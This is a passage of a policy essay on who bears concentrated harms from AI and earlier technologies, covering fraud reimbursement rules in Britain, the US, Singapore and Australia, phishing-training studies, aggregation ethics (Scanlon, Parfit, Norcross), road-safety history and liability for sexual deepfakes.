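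Experts can turn this argument against the people it is supposed to help by overruling anyone who says she is fine. Someone who reports a good life after becoming disabled knows more about that life than a researcher who assumes she has lowered her standards. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains how the philosopher Serene Khader tries to avoid this problem. She treats oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably among poor options, and holds that an adaptive preference is bad because it fails to lead to a flourishing life. On this view, a girl who doesn't report a picture may have judged correctly that reporting it would do her more harm than good. Other victims really are little affected, as some told Umbach and colleagues, and there is no reason to correct them.

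Schools can learn more about why pupils stay silent by making it easier to get help and seeing how many use it. A school could let pupils report pictures anonymously and make one member of staff responsible for getting the pictures removed that day. If reports tripled, many of the pupils who had kept quiet before probably did mind. If hardly anyone used the service, and pupils who had been targeted said in an anonymous survey that they didn't need it, the school would have much better reason to believe them.

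## Who bears the loss when AI-assisted fraud succeeds?

Who bears the loss depends largely on where the victim banks. A British customer tricked into transferring £10,000 usually gets nearly all of it back from two payment firms, while an American who makes the same mistake usually has no legal right to any of it. Fraud is a useful comparison because money can be returned, unlike the distress caused by a sexual deepfake, so countries have been able to try different ways of dividing the loss. When Britain moved most of the loss to payment firms, the firms did more to prevent fraud, and there is little sign so far that customers became careless.

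### How much do people lose?

A fraudster can clone someone's voice from a short recording and use it to phone her parents, saying she has been arrested and needs money. Fraudsters can also use language models to keep up fake romances with many people at once, in any language. Criminals also use AI to generate social media profiles and identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The stories fraudsters tell are mostly old. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, and the FTC (2026) says some of the costliest of these scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, that persuades people to move their money to "protect" it.

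In 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time, recording 22,364 with losses of $893 million (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). The average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the $20,699 average for all complaints, though criminals may use AI more in the kinds of fraud that were already the most lucrative. AI-related complaints accounted for only about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported internet crime losses. The real share is probably higher, because someone fooled by a good voice clone has no reason to mention AI in a complaint.

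Older victims tend to lose more. In FTC data for 2024, the median reported loss was $1,000 for people in their 70s and about $417 for people in their 20s. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, attributes this partly to older people having more to lose. The average loss reported to the FBI by people aged 60 and over was much higher, at $38,500 in 2025, because a few very large losses raise an average without changing the median. According to HousingWire, more than 12,400 people in this age group, about 6% of those who complained, each lost over $100,000. Much of the harm therefore falls on a small share of victims, and someone who loses her savings at 75 has little time to earn them again.

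Most victims never report a fraud. Older Americans reported losing $2.4 billion to the FTC and its partners in 2024, but the agency estimated that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion (AllMind's *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*). The range is wide because nobody knows how often people with very large losses fail to report them. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans of all ages lost $148 billion to online crime in 2025, seven times the FBI's total (beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026)). Its estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's figure, so it doesn't seem to be separate evidence about AI.

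### Does it help to tell people to be careful?

Governments and banks tell everyone to be vigilant. The FTC (2025) reports that its campaign for older adults has distributed more than 23.5 million factsheets, bookmarks and other items since 2014. A bookmark costs little, but the people who read it have to do the work of being careful.

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that people are often right to ignore security advice, because following it would take more time than it saves. Advice is worth following only if its yearly burden is less than Δ*p* × *H*, where *H* is the harm an attack does to a victim and Δ*p* is how much the advice lowers the yearly chance of becoming one. Suppose an attack hits 1% of people each year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. That averages six minutes per person per year, so even advice that stopped every attack would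 be worth following only if it took less than a second a day.

Herley applied this to phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message with a link to a fake website, often to steal passwords. American phishing losses were about $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online, less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. If all those adults had spent a minute a day checking web addresses, their time, valued at twice the minimum wage, would have been worth $15.9 billion a year, more than 260 times the losses from phishing.

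This argument depended on losses being small and on banks absorbing nearly all of them, as Herley found American banks did when somebody stole a password. Neither is true of AI-assisted fraud. By coincidence, $15.9 billion is also what Americans reported losing to fraud in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. A minute of caution a day might therefore be worthwhile today if it prevented all fraud. No advice comes close to doing that, so Herley's point still counts against giving people long lists of daily chores.

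Training doesn't seem to make people much better at spotting phishing either. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Its security staff randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different emails. In four of the groups, people who clicked on the link saw a training page. In the fifth, they saw only an error message.

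The trained groups clicked on 1.7 percentage points fewer emails than the untrained one. The email's content mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The medical centre also required an annual security course, and people who had just taken it did no better than those who had taken it a year earlier.

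One reason is that few people read the training page. More than half of visits ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in fewer than a quarter. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Other studies disagree about whether more training would help. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2021) found that voluntary training after a click seemed to backfire, with 801 people in the trained group falling for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained group. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that regular simulated emails with immediate feedback reduced susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months, though its design couldn't fully rule out other explanations, and at least 35.5% of employees still fell for an email at some point. Frequent practice may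 well help, but organisations that use it should still expect some staff to click.

All three experiments used work email, which is very different from a phone call in which a man hears what sounds like his daughter crying. There is some evidence that public campaigns help with personal fraud. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, partly credits education campaigns for a fall in scams in which criminals impersonate the police or bank staff. But banks were strengthening their own checks at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the campaigns contributed.

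The most promising advice is probably to hang up when a caller asks for money and ring back on a number you already have. It takes no time on most days, so it passes Herley's test, and it works even if the cloned voice is perfect. It won't help someone who has fallen in love with a fraudster over several months, because she would be ringing the fraudster back.

### The same transfer under four sets of rules

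In American law, who bears the loss depends largely on who makes the transfer. If a fraudster uses a stolen password to take money from an account, a federal rule called Regulation E limits the customer's loss to $50, provided she reports it within two days of discovering it. She keeps this protection even if she carelessly wrote her PIN on her card. But if the fraudster persuades her to send the money herself, the law generally treats the payment as authorised, and the bank owes her nothing. Voice clones and AI-written messages are particularly useful for this second kind of fraud.

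American victims who act fast sometimes recover their money. In 2024 the FBI asked banks to freeze payments in 2,651 cases, and the banks froze $469 million of the $651.5 million lost. But the frozen money was less than 3% of the $16.6 billion people reported losing to internet crime that year.

Since 7 October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required payment firms to reimburse most people who are tricked into making a bank transfer. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. The customer may have to bear up to £100 of the loss. Firms can refuse to pay a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning through extreme carelessness, but they have to make allowances for vulnerable customers. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers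 to another account the customer controls, or claims made more than 13 months after the payment.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, assigns losses according to whether the bank or the telecoms company failed in its duties. Banks must, among other things, send customers real-time alerts about transactions, and telecoms companies must filter out certain scam texts. If the bank failed, it pays the whole loss. If only the telecoms company failed, it pays. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss. The framework only covers phishing in which the fraudster gets the customer's login details and makes the payment, so a person who makes the transfer herself has no claim under it.

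Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, is meant to cover digital platforms as well as banks and telecoms companies. Once the government designates an industry, companies in it must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and can face large fines if they don't. Victims can seek compensation from a company that broke these rules, but they have no automatic right to a refund. This is fairer to a bank that did everything it could, but harder on victims, who rarely know what a bank or platform did internally.

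The table compares what would happen to £10,000, or its equivalent in local currency, if a fraudster using a cloned voice persuaded a woman to send it to an account at another bank in her country.

| Country | What she loses | What companies lose |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Up to £100, if her claim qualifies | About £4,950 for each of the two payment firms |
| United States | Usually all of it | Usually nothing |
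| Singapore | All of it, under the framework | Nothing, under the framework |
| Australia | All of it, unless a company broke its duties | Compensation, if a company broke its duties |

In the British case, her bank deducts the £100 excess and returns £9,900, and the fraudster's bank pays half of that, £4,950. Without a reimbursement rule, she would lose the full £10,000 and the banks would lose nothing. The fraudster gets £10,000 either way, but the rule gives both banks a financial reason to stop him. If the fraudster's bank could have caught him by spending another £1,000 on checks, it would have saved £3,950 overall under the British rule. Without the rule, it would have spent £1,000 to protect another bank's customer and saved nothing itself.

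### What happened in Britain?

According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, losses to these scams were about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms also returned 65% of the money customers lost, up from 54% under an earlier voluntary code. The PSR (2026) puts the share at 88% for the first 18 months, but that figure excludes claims that firms judged to be outside the rule.

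Every firm came under the rule at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected firms to compare them with. The best evidence that the rule mattered comes from the firms that received stolen money. Before October 2024, they had little financial reason to look for fraudsters among their own customers. Afterwards, the five firms with the worst records cut the rate of fraudulent money arriving in their accounts by 52% to 94%, while the five with the best records cut it by at most 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures often improve a little anyway, but these drops are very large, and many firms said the rule had motivated or accelerated their work against fraud.

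So far, reimbursement doesn't seem to have made customers less careful, although some people expected this effect, which economists call moral hazard. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer hadn't been careful enough, and that share was lower in early 2026 than in the previous year. In a PSR survey reported in FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, victims who had got their money back said they felt more vigilant. Firms confirmed that only 0.5% of claims by value were faked, although some suspected more than they could prove.

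Those numbers are a weaker test of the prediction than they appear. Firms told Frontier Economics that they found it hard to reject claims from careless customers even when they wanted to, so the low rejection rate may partly reflect how strict the standard is. In January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule. People can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of, so the prediction could still come true as more of them find out. Even then, I expect the effect to be small, because refunds aren't guaranteed and the fraud itself is upsetting. In the PSR's survey, 85% of victims reported long-term effects.

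The firms' total bill for refunds hardly changed, because they refunded a larger share of smaller losses. But they spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. Most could absorb this, though refund costs at one firm rose by 2.6% of its revenue, and firms may eventually recover some of it through higher charges. If they do, millions of customers will each pay slightly more to protect a few from large losses.

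Frontier Economics concludes that the rule's benefits exceeded its costs by £17 million to £29 million a year. That conclusion is less certain than the fall in fraud, because some criminals may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule had caused all of that increase, the net fall in fraud would be £34 million, less than the firms' extra spending. The rule probably caused only part of the increase, and domestic fraud might have grown without it, partly because of AI. The calculation also omits the distress that roughly 35,000 fewer scams a year would have spared people.

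More recently, losses from transfers that victims were tricked into making rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The total includes international payments and larger companies, and scams are counted when the firm closes the claim, which can be long after the payment. But the number of cases also rose by 25%, and more than two-thirds were purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive. Victims usually notice these quickly, so delays are unlikely to explain the whole increase. Refunds cover much of victims' losses, but they haven't stopped criminals from finding new victims.

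The losses that remain in Britain fall unevenly. Some firms returned 94% of what their customers lost and others only 21%, although differences in record-keeping explain part of the gap. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because of the customer's lack of care, while others never used that exception. The £100 excess takes most of the refund from someone who paid £150 for a fake concert ticket, but only 1% from someone who lost £10,000. Investment fraud causes the largest losses, and its victims can take so long to realise what has happened that they miss the deadline for claiming. Among 594 cases handled by Refundee, a company that helps victims claim, the average delay was up to 18 months, which is five months past the deadline.

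Victims also have to ask for the money, and only about half do, according to the January 2025 survey. The 65% refund rate doesn't include unreported losses. Many of those who don't ask probably lost small amounts, but some may be too ashamed to tell their bank or may not know that they can claim.

The companies that put fraudsters in touch with their victims pay none of these refunds. In the first half of 2026, 58% of British cases began on online platforms and another 16% on telecoms networks. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance complains that reimbursement "is not stopping" fraud and calls for the communications regulator to impose tougher duties on the largest platforms. Banks want others to share the bill, but they have a point, because a bank sees only the payment, often after weeks of persuasion, whereas a platform can remove the fake advertisement before anyone answers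 it.

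## Do arguments for adaptation discount harms that fall on few people?

Some arguments for adaptation discount harms that fall on few people, usually by adding up losses without identifying who bears them, or by citing a past success without counting the people hurt in the process. Nobody has shown that most arguments for adaptation do this, and several clearly don't.

One way to test whether an argument for tolerating a harm, or for handling it in a certain way, discounts concentrated harm is to keep the total loss the same but move it from many people to a few. If the conclusion never changes, however few people bear the loss, the argument discounts concentrated harm. The test only works on close decisions. A safeguard that costs £10 and prevents thousands of pounds of damage is worth having whoever would have suffered the damage, so the conclusion would stay the same even if the argument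 didn't discount concentrated harm.

### A minute each, or 694 days

Suppose a new AI tool wastes one minute of time for each of a million people. Suppose instead that it wastes a million minutes of one woman's time, about 694 days, and nobody else loses anything. The government could prevent either outcome for £300,000, which is 30p from each of a million taxpayers.

Plain cost-benefit analysis converts the lost time into money and compares it with the cost of prevention. If an hour is worth £15, a minute is worth 25p and a million minutes are worth £250,000. This is less than the £300,000 cost of prevention, so the analyst advises against prevention in both versions. By the test, the method discounts concentrated harm.

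An economist could reply that the price is wrong. Most people would give up a minute for nothing, but hardly anyone would give up 694 days for £250,000. If the analyst asked people what they would accept, the woman's loss would be valued much higher and the advice might change. That is a good reason to ask, but it also means the two losses weren't equal, and the test concerns losses that are equally bad in total.

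Another reply is that the taxpayers could compensate her. They save £300,000, or 30p each, by not preventing the harm, so they could pay her £250,000 and still be £50,000 better off. But cost-benefit analysis usually requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers, so not preventing the harm can pass the test even if nobody pays the woman for the two years she lost.

Some analysts give extra weight to losses that fall on people who are badly off. This can protect small groups, but a mild weighting applied over a whole lifetime makes little difference. Suppose a minute counts twice as much for someone who has half as many good minutes left. If the woman had 40 years ahead of her, 694 days is less than 5% of them, so the weighting raises her loss only from £250,000 to about £256,000 and the advice stays the same. If the analyst looks only at the three years around the harm, the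 woman loses almost two-thirds of that time. Her weighted loss is then about £396,000, which makes prevention worth paying for.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects adding up harms across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that a rule is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it, and that people may object only on their own behalf. Complaints therefore have to be compared one person at a time. In the first version, each taxpayer would pay 30p to save somebody a minute worth 25p, so prevention isn't worthwhile. In the second, prevention would save one woman 694 days, so her complaint is much stronger than that of any taxpayer who would pay 30p. Hers would probably still be stronger if prevention cost each taxpayer £30, or £30 million in all, which is 120 times what plain cost-benefit analysis would allow.

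### Can many small losses outweigh a large one?

Scanlon's best-known example is an accident at a television station during a World Cup match. Heavy equipment has fallen on a technician, Jones, who is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast for 15 minutes, and a huge number of people are watching. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue Jones at once, however many viewers there are. Most people agree. Anyone who simply adds up the viewers' disappointment has to explain why a large enough audience wouldn't justify leaving him there.

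However, a society that always followed the person-by-person rule would ruin itself with rescues, because the rule never adds up small costs. Suppose the same choice came up a million times, with a different taxpayer in danger each time. At £30 a rescue, each taxpayer would pay £30 million to avoid a loss that the analyst valued at £250,000.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit warned against ignoring small effects in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that slightly increases the current reaching each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause agony. Someone who receives insults from a thousand strangers is in a similar position, since each stranger sent only one message. But the small harms in Parfit's example add up within each victim, unlike the minute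 that each of a million people loses to junk mail. Parfit also criticised Scanlon's theory, arguing that it should allow adding up across people and protect the worst off by giving their losses extra weight.

Alastair Norcross goes further in *Comparing Harms* (1997) and argues that enough headaches could outweigh a death. He points out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people accept the higher one because it saves drivers time. If small conveniences can never outweigh a death, he says, the higher limit is indefensible.

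A plausible defense of these arguments is that everybody might accept a small risk in exchange for a benefit before knowing who will be unlucky. A driver who saves a few minutes a day, for example, also runs a slightly higher risk of dying. This defense is weaker if some people take most of the risk and others get most of the convenience. A child who walks to school gains little from fast cars but could still be hit by one. The risk of appearing in a sexual deepfake is also uneven, since strangers who make them for an audience overwhelmingly choose women.

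A compromise is to add up only losses of roughly comparable severity, an idea Scanlon himself took seriously. On this view, no number of lost minutes would outweigh one person's 694 days, but several people losing a year each might. It is hard to say exactly which losses are comparable, but the compromise fits most people's judgement about Jones without requiring society to spend unlimited sums on each rescue. It also gives the few some protection that they lack when all losses are simply added up.

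### Who is missing from the road safety story?

Like Norcross, advocates of adaptation use roads as an example. Bernardi and colleagues write that society typically adapts to the risks of a new technology over time, and cite the rise and fall of pedestrian collisions in Britain. According to Our World in Data's *How Britain built some of the world's safest roads* (2025), pedestrian deaths have fallen by 75% since 1990, from about 1,600 a year to 400. Child deaths on the roads fell from more than 600 in 1980 to fewer than 50 in 2021. The article gives much of the credit to speed limits, including 20 mph zones around schools, and cites research on 40 European cities in which such limits cut deaths by 37%. These limits require drivers, who are the source of the danger, to adapt.

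Many people died before that success, and they weren't a random sample of the people who benefited from cars. Norton (2007), in *Street Rivals*, estimates that traffic probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians. Around 1923, half of those pedestrians were children under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, a radio documentary in which Norton appears.

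Norton mainly describes how the blame moved. In 1910, most Americans thought that people on foot, including children at play, belonged in the street, and that a motorist who drove fast was responsible for the consequences. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions to require a device on every car that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. The device was meant to prevent harm at its source. The local car trade paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it by a wide margin. Norton argues that the industry learned from the scare that it had to change people's idea of what a street was for.

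One of its tools was the word "jaywalker". A jay was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too backward to know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling pedestrians that they were jaywalking. In New York, a clown let a slow-moving Model T hit him again and again while the crowd laughed. In Detroit, 1,300 schoolchildren watched a jury of pupils try a 12-year-old for jaywalking and sentence the child to wash blackboards for a week. One trade journal told the public that "we have to adapt ourselves to the changes".

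The industry also influenced the accident statistics that newspapers published. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented nearly all the big manufacturers, gave newspapers forms for reporting accidents. It used the completed forms to decide who had been at fault and sent the totals back for publication. Before the first form came in, one of its leaders was already saying that pedestrians caused most accidents. The word "jaywalker" and its variants appeared in 124 articles in five big newspapers in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922. A New York traffic magistrate suspected that the talk of jaywalkers was being used to hide motorists' failings.

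Norton's account is good evidence that "society adapted" can mean that the stronger party persuaded the weaker one to get out of the way. It doesn't make the car industry solely responsible, though. Cincinnati's voters had a choice, and many Americans wanted to drive. Some of the new measures probably protected pedestrians too, such as the tunnels that Los Angeles built under roads near schools.

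Britain had a milder version of the same dispute. Moran, in *Crossing the Road in Britain, 1931-1976*, describes a safety association that relied heavily on money from motoring interests. It opposed the driving test and the return of a speed limit in the early 1930s, and wanted to educate people who didn't drive, especially children. Between 1927 and 1937, 14,000 children died on British roads. Salford's chief constable said in 1929 that in many cases "the inquest should return a verdict of suicide by the pedestrian". Some of the injured also had to bear the cost themselves. In 1938 a judge refused compensation to a man hit by a car on a pedestrian crossing, because he had been standing on the pavement moments earlier and hadn't looked as if he was about to cross.

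### The children who stopped walking alone

Road deaths can fall because the roads have become safer or because people stay off them. Mayer Hillman surveyed how English children got about in 1971, and he and John Adams went back to the same schools in 1990. In *The demise of the free-range child*, Adams recalls that the change was more dramatic than they had expected. The share of seven- and eight-year-olds who went to school without an adult had fallen from 80% to 9%.

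Hillman and Adams published *One False Move* with John Whitelegg. A follow-up report, the Policy Studies Institute's *Children's independent mobility*, summarises the argument. Between 1971 and 1990, traffic in Britain nearly doubled while child deaths on the roads nearly halved. The three researchers thought deaths had fallen because parents had removed their children from the danger, whereas the usual explanation was that roads had become safer. Parents said they were afraid of traffic. They also spent much more time escorting their children, often by car, which made the roads more dangerous for the children who still walked. *Children's Freedom and Safety* (Hillman and Adams, 2023) concludes that accident statistics are a misleading measure of children's safety.

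This withdrawal was nationwide, and it appeared in the official figures as an improvement. Car ownership didn't make it inevitable, because German children in comparable areas had much more freedom even though more German families had cars.

Withdrawal explains only part of the fall in deaths. Between 1985 and 1992, the death rate of child pedestrians in England and Wales fell by 37% per child but by only 24% per mile walked, so about three-fifths of the fall came from safer walking and two-fifths from less walking. Some of the walking may have been safer because parents held their children's hands. The large improvement after 1990 is even harder to attribute to withdrawal, at least among the youngest pupils, because only 9% of seven- and eight-year-olds still went to school alone.

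Older pupils did lose some more freedom. According to Travelwest's *Further evidence of declining independent mobility among children in England*, 35% of primary pupils could go home from school alone in 1990 and 25% in 2010. *Pediatric emergency department visits for pedestrian and bicyclist injuries in the US* attributes the early fall in American injuries mainly to children spending less time active outdoors. Between 2007 and 2012, however, walking to school became more common while injury rates continued to fall. Safer routes to school may have helped, and if so, this adaptation gave children back some of their freedom.

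The remaining danger falls unevenly. The think tank IPPR estimated that a child pedestrian was four times as likely to be injured in England's most deprived ward as in its least deprived, after allowing for differences in density and road layout. In 2019, about 1,200 pedestrians under 15 were killed or seriously injured in England, according to *A decade of child pedestrian safety in England*.

Bernardi and colleagues credit good planning with part of the fall in pedestrian deaths, so they aren't telling society to wait for the problem to solve itself. But they use the history as evidence that societies adapt, and that conclusion would be the same whether the people killed had been evenly split between drivers and walkers or had almost all been children. Anyone who uses this history as a model for AI should also count the people who died before the speed limits worked and the children who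 stayed indoors.

### Fire, electricity and the happy ending

Zaremba, writing for the OpenAI Foundation, uses the older examples of fire and electricity. Fire burned down cities until societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants and professional fire departments. Early electricity killed workers and bystanders until there were insulated wires, independent testing and a national safety code. Now a child can safely switch on a light, which Zaremba calls "what resilience looks like when it's done well".

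The essay mentions the deaths but doesn't say how many people died, who they were or whether anybody compensated their families. Its praise for the result would be the same whether the dead were a few hundred electrical workers or people from every part of society, so by the test, the historical argument discounts concentrated harm.

Zaremba's conclusion is less open to the charge. He argues for spending money early because resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, while AI is changing within years. He also says that no such technology "ever made itself safe". Someone worried about the electrocuted workers would want the same spending, but would probably set some of it aside for people hurt before the safeguards arrive.

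### Averages and organised interests

Averaging can make a severe harm to a few people look like a small inconvenience for everyone. Herley's calculation about security advice converts a loss of ten hours for one person in a hundred into an average of six minutes each. This does little damage when the ten hours go to tedious phone calls. But if victims at the same rate each lose 1,000 hours to therapy, missed school and removal requests, the average is still only ten hours, which an official may consider acceptable.

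The choice of average matters too. Our World in Data reports that British road deaths per mile driven have fallen 22-fold since 1950, and that the number of deaths has also fallen. Suppose ten pedestrians die each year in a town, and people there start driving twice as far. If ten still die each year, the rate per mile has halved, but the pedestrians are no safer. The equivalent for AI would be to count deepfakes per million images generated, a rate that could fall every year while more girls became targets.

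A safety rule based only on how much harm a whole society can absorb, like the one in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, discounts harms to small groups more plainly than most arguments for adaptation do, because a country of 60 million can absorb almost anything that happens to 300 people. To avoid this, the rule would also have to limit the harm that any one person may suffer.

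Politics can have the same effect even when the costs and benefits are added up correctly. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. If a rule would cost five companies £10 million each and save a million people £100 each, the companies will lobby against it, but most of the people won't write a letter supporting it, even though their total gain would be twice the companies' total loss.

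Victims of concentrated harm often struggle to organize, because most don't know one another, many are children or ashamed, and nobody knows in advance that she will be one. Olson's theory seems to suggest that they should do well, since each has a great deal at stake. Some do, and Holly Jacobs's campaign group helped to win bans on sharing nude pictures without consent, which all 50 American states now have. But in 1923, car manufacturers knew what speed governors would do to their sales, while the children whom the governors would have saved couldn't form an association because nobody could tell which children they were.

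### The five cases side by side

The table compares the five earlier cases and shows where each kind of cost mainly fell.

| Case | Adaptation work | Residual harm | Withdrawal | Errors made by defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Mail providers, whose customers pay; recipients delete the rest | Seconds for most people; large losses for a few who answer frauds | Small firms that give up their own mail servers | Lost mail, especially from small senders |
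| Manipulated photographs | Editors and fact-checkers; witnesses who must prove that footage is real | Viewers who feel worse about their bodies; women in sexual composites | Little evidence | True pictures that people dismiss as fake |
| Online harassment | Targets and cautious onlookers; later, platforms | Mild for most targets; severe for a minority | Jobs, talks, homes and unwritten posts | False reports against targets; stalkers who go free |
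| Sexual deepfakes | The people depicted; increasingly, platforms and the police | Lasting distress, lost schooling and lost careers for some | Deleted accounts and abandoned career plans | Lawful pictures removed; real victims disbelieved |
| AI-assisted fraud | Banks, and everyone who has to be careful | Payment firms in Britain; usually the victim in the United States | Some people who avoid banking online | Refunds refused to some careless victims; a few false claims paid |

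When people say that society has adapted successfully to a harm, they already take into account how widely it was spread. If the $20 billion that spam cost Americans each year had fallen on 20,000 people, each would have lost $1 million, and few would say that society had learned to live with spam. Spam is therefore a poor precedent for sexual deepfakes, which harm some of the people depicted far more than everyone else.

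Fraud is the only case in which a country deliberately changed who bears the remaining loss. Britain did this by making payment firms reimburse most victims of bank-transfer fraud. If we only added up gains and losses, this would count mainly as a transfer from banks to customers. Its main human benefit is that losses that would have ruined a few people are spread across many, at a small cost to each.

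### The case for the defence

Prevention also harms some people, and arguments for it can discount those harms when they fall on few. Suppose a developer stops its AI model from describing photographs of identifiable people, to make stalking harder. Most users lose little, but a blind user may lose the easiest way of finding out who is in a family photograph. An advocate who says that the average user will hardly notice has discounted the blind user's loss. Similarly, withholding a model from the public delays a small hospital more than a well-funded criminal gang.

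A protective measure can badly hurt a minority, as the blackout did in wartime Britain. The blackout was meant to protect everyone from bombing, but Moran reports that 4,133 people died on the roads in the first four months of the war, 2,657 of them pedestrians. For a while, the roads were more dangerous than serving in the armed forces. These deaths don't prove the blackout was a mistake, because nobody knows how many people bombers would have killed in lighted cities. The government had to compare the deaths each policy would cause, and anyone choosing between adaptation and prevention has to do the same.

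Some adaptation also helps the worst-off people most. If a speed limit cuts injuries by the same percentage everywhere, it prevents four times as many injuries per child in England's most deprived ward as in its least deprived. Free help with software repairs is more useful to a struggling hospital than to a bank with its own security team. A mail filter probably most helps the few people who would have believed the fraudster. Critics who treat every call for adaptation as a request for victims to toughen up will oppose some of the measures that would help those victims most.

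Other arguments for adaptation leave victims without help but don't discount concentrated harm. Thomas Wells, a philosopher who thinks a shrug is the right response to sexual deepfakes, argues that there is hardly any loss once nobody believes the pictures. He doesn't claim that many people's gains outweigh a few women's losses, so moving the loss from many people to a few can't test his argument. Answering him requires evidence that people act on pictures they don't believe, and that the women depicted mind the pictures even when nobody believes them.

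It is much harder to show that arguments for adaptation *systematically* discount harms that fall on few people, because a handful of striking examples can't establish how often this happens. Several proposals for adapting to AI consider who would lose. Bernardi and colleagues want planners to take account of everyone with a stake in a decision, Großmann wants resilience to take account of where the harms fall, and Narayanan and Kapoor would compensate people who lose out from automation. These proposals are prominent, and a random sample might show less or more concern for those people.

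Nobody appears to have published a review that settles this question. A researcher could draw a random sample of the papers and policy statements from the past few years that recommend adapting to some AI harm. Two people would independently record whether each one names the likely losers, whether it says who would compensate them, and whether its conclusion would still hold if the whole loss fell on a few people. They would also need to do this for a sample of arguments for prevention. If half of each sample failed these tests, the problem would lie in policy arguments generally rather than in arguments for adaptation.

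## How can the cost be moved away from the people harmed?

The law can move the cost to whoever could have prevented the harm, or to a fund that many people pay into. Liability works best when victims can find a company with money and prove what it did. A fund can help when the abuser is anonymous or has no money, but only if somebody has to keep paying into it.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost, whether or not that party was at fault. That party would then prevent the accidents that are cheaper to prevent than to pay for. According to Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he also counted the cost of running the system and a cost that depends on how widely a loss is spread.

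### Who could prevent a fake nude most cheaply?

Suppose people use an image tool to make 1,000 sexual deepfakes a year. The tool's maker could spend £200,000 on a filter that stops 800 of them, which is £250 per deepfake prevented. A platform could spend £500,000 to block 500 when users try to post them, which is £1,000 per deepfake blocked. Or a million possible targets could keep their photographs offline. Even if this prevented 500 deepfakes and each person minded it only as much as losing £20, the cost would be equivalent to £40,000 per deepfake prevented.

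In this example, the abuser should pay first because he could prevent the harm at no expense by not making the picture. But he may be impossible to find or unable to pay, in which case the maker of the tool should pay next.

The fair comparison is between the effort of filtering and the effort of the million people who would have had to delete their photographs, because nobody knew beforehand which girl the classmate would choose. A court that looked only at the case in front of it could get a different answer, because the girl could have taken a few seconds to delete the photograph he used, which seems like less effort than any filter would take.

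The principle gives a less clear answer for general image tools, because a filter also blocks some lawful pictures, and their value is hard to estimate. If the tool runs on a model that anyone can download, the developer can't add a filter to copies people already have, so an app or a hosting company might be the cheapest avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the economist Mario Rizzo's argument that the cheapest avoider is too elusive for courts to identify.

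Uncertainty also weakens the motive to prevent harm. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that when either of two parties could prevent an accident, but neither knows whose precautions are cheaper, both take too little care. Each party's care protects the other from liability, so each gets only part of the benefit of its own spending. A tool maker and a platform could be in this position. If the law gave each a definite share of the liability, as Britain's reimbursement rule does for banks, they would at least know what they stood to lose.

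Lawmakers also have to decide when the company pays. If it spends *x* on safeguards, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of a harm that costs *h*, society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so that sum is also its own expected cost. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. Once its filter is good enough to count as reasonable care, it doesn't pay for the deepfakes that still get through, so it can ignore them even when deciding whether to offer the tool free to millions more people.

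### How America compensates people injured by vaccines

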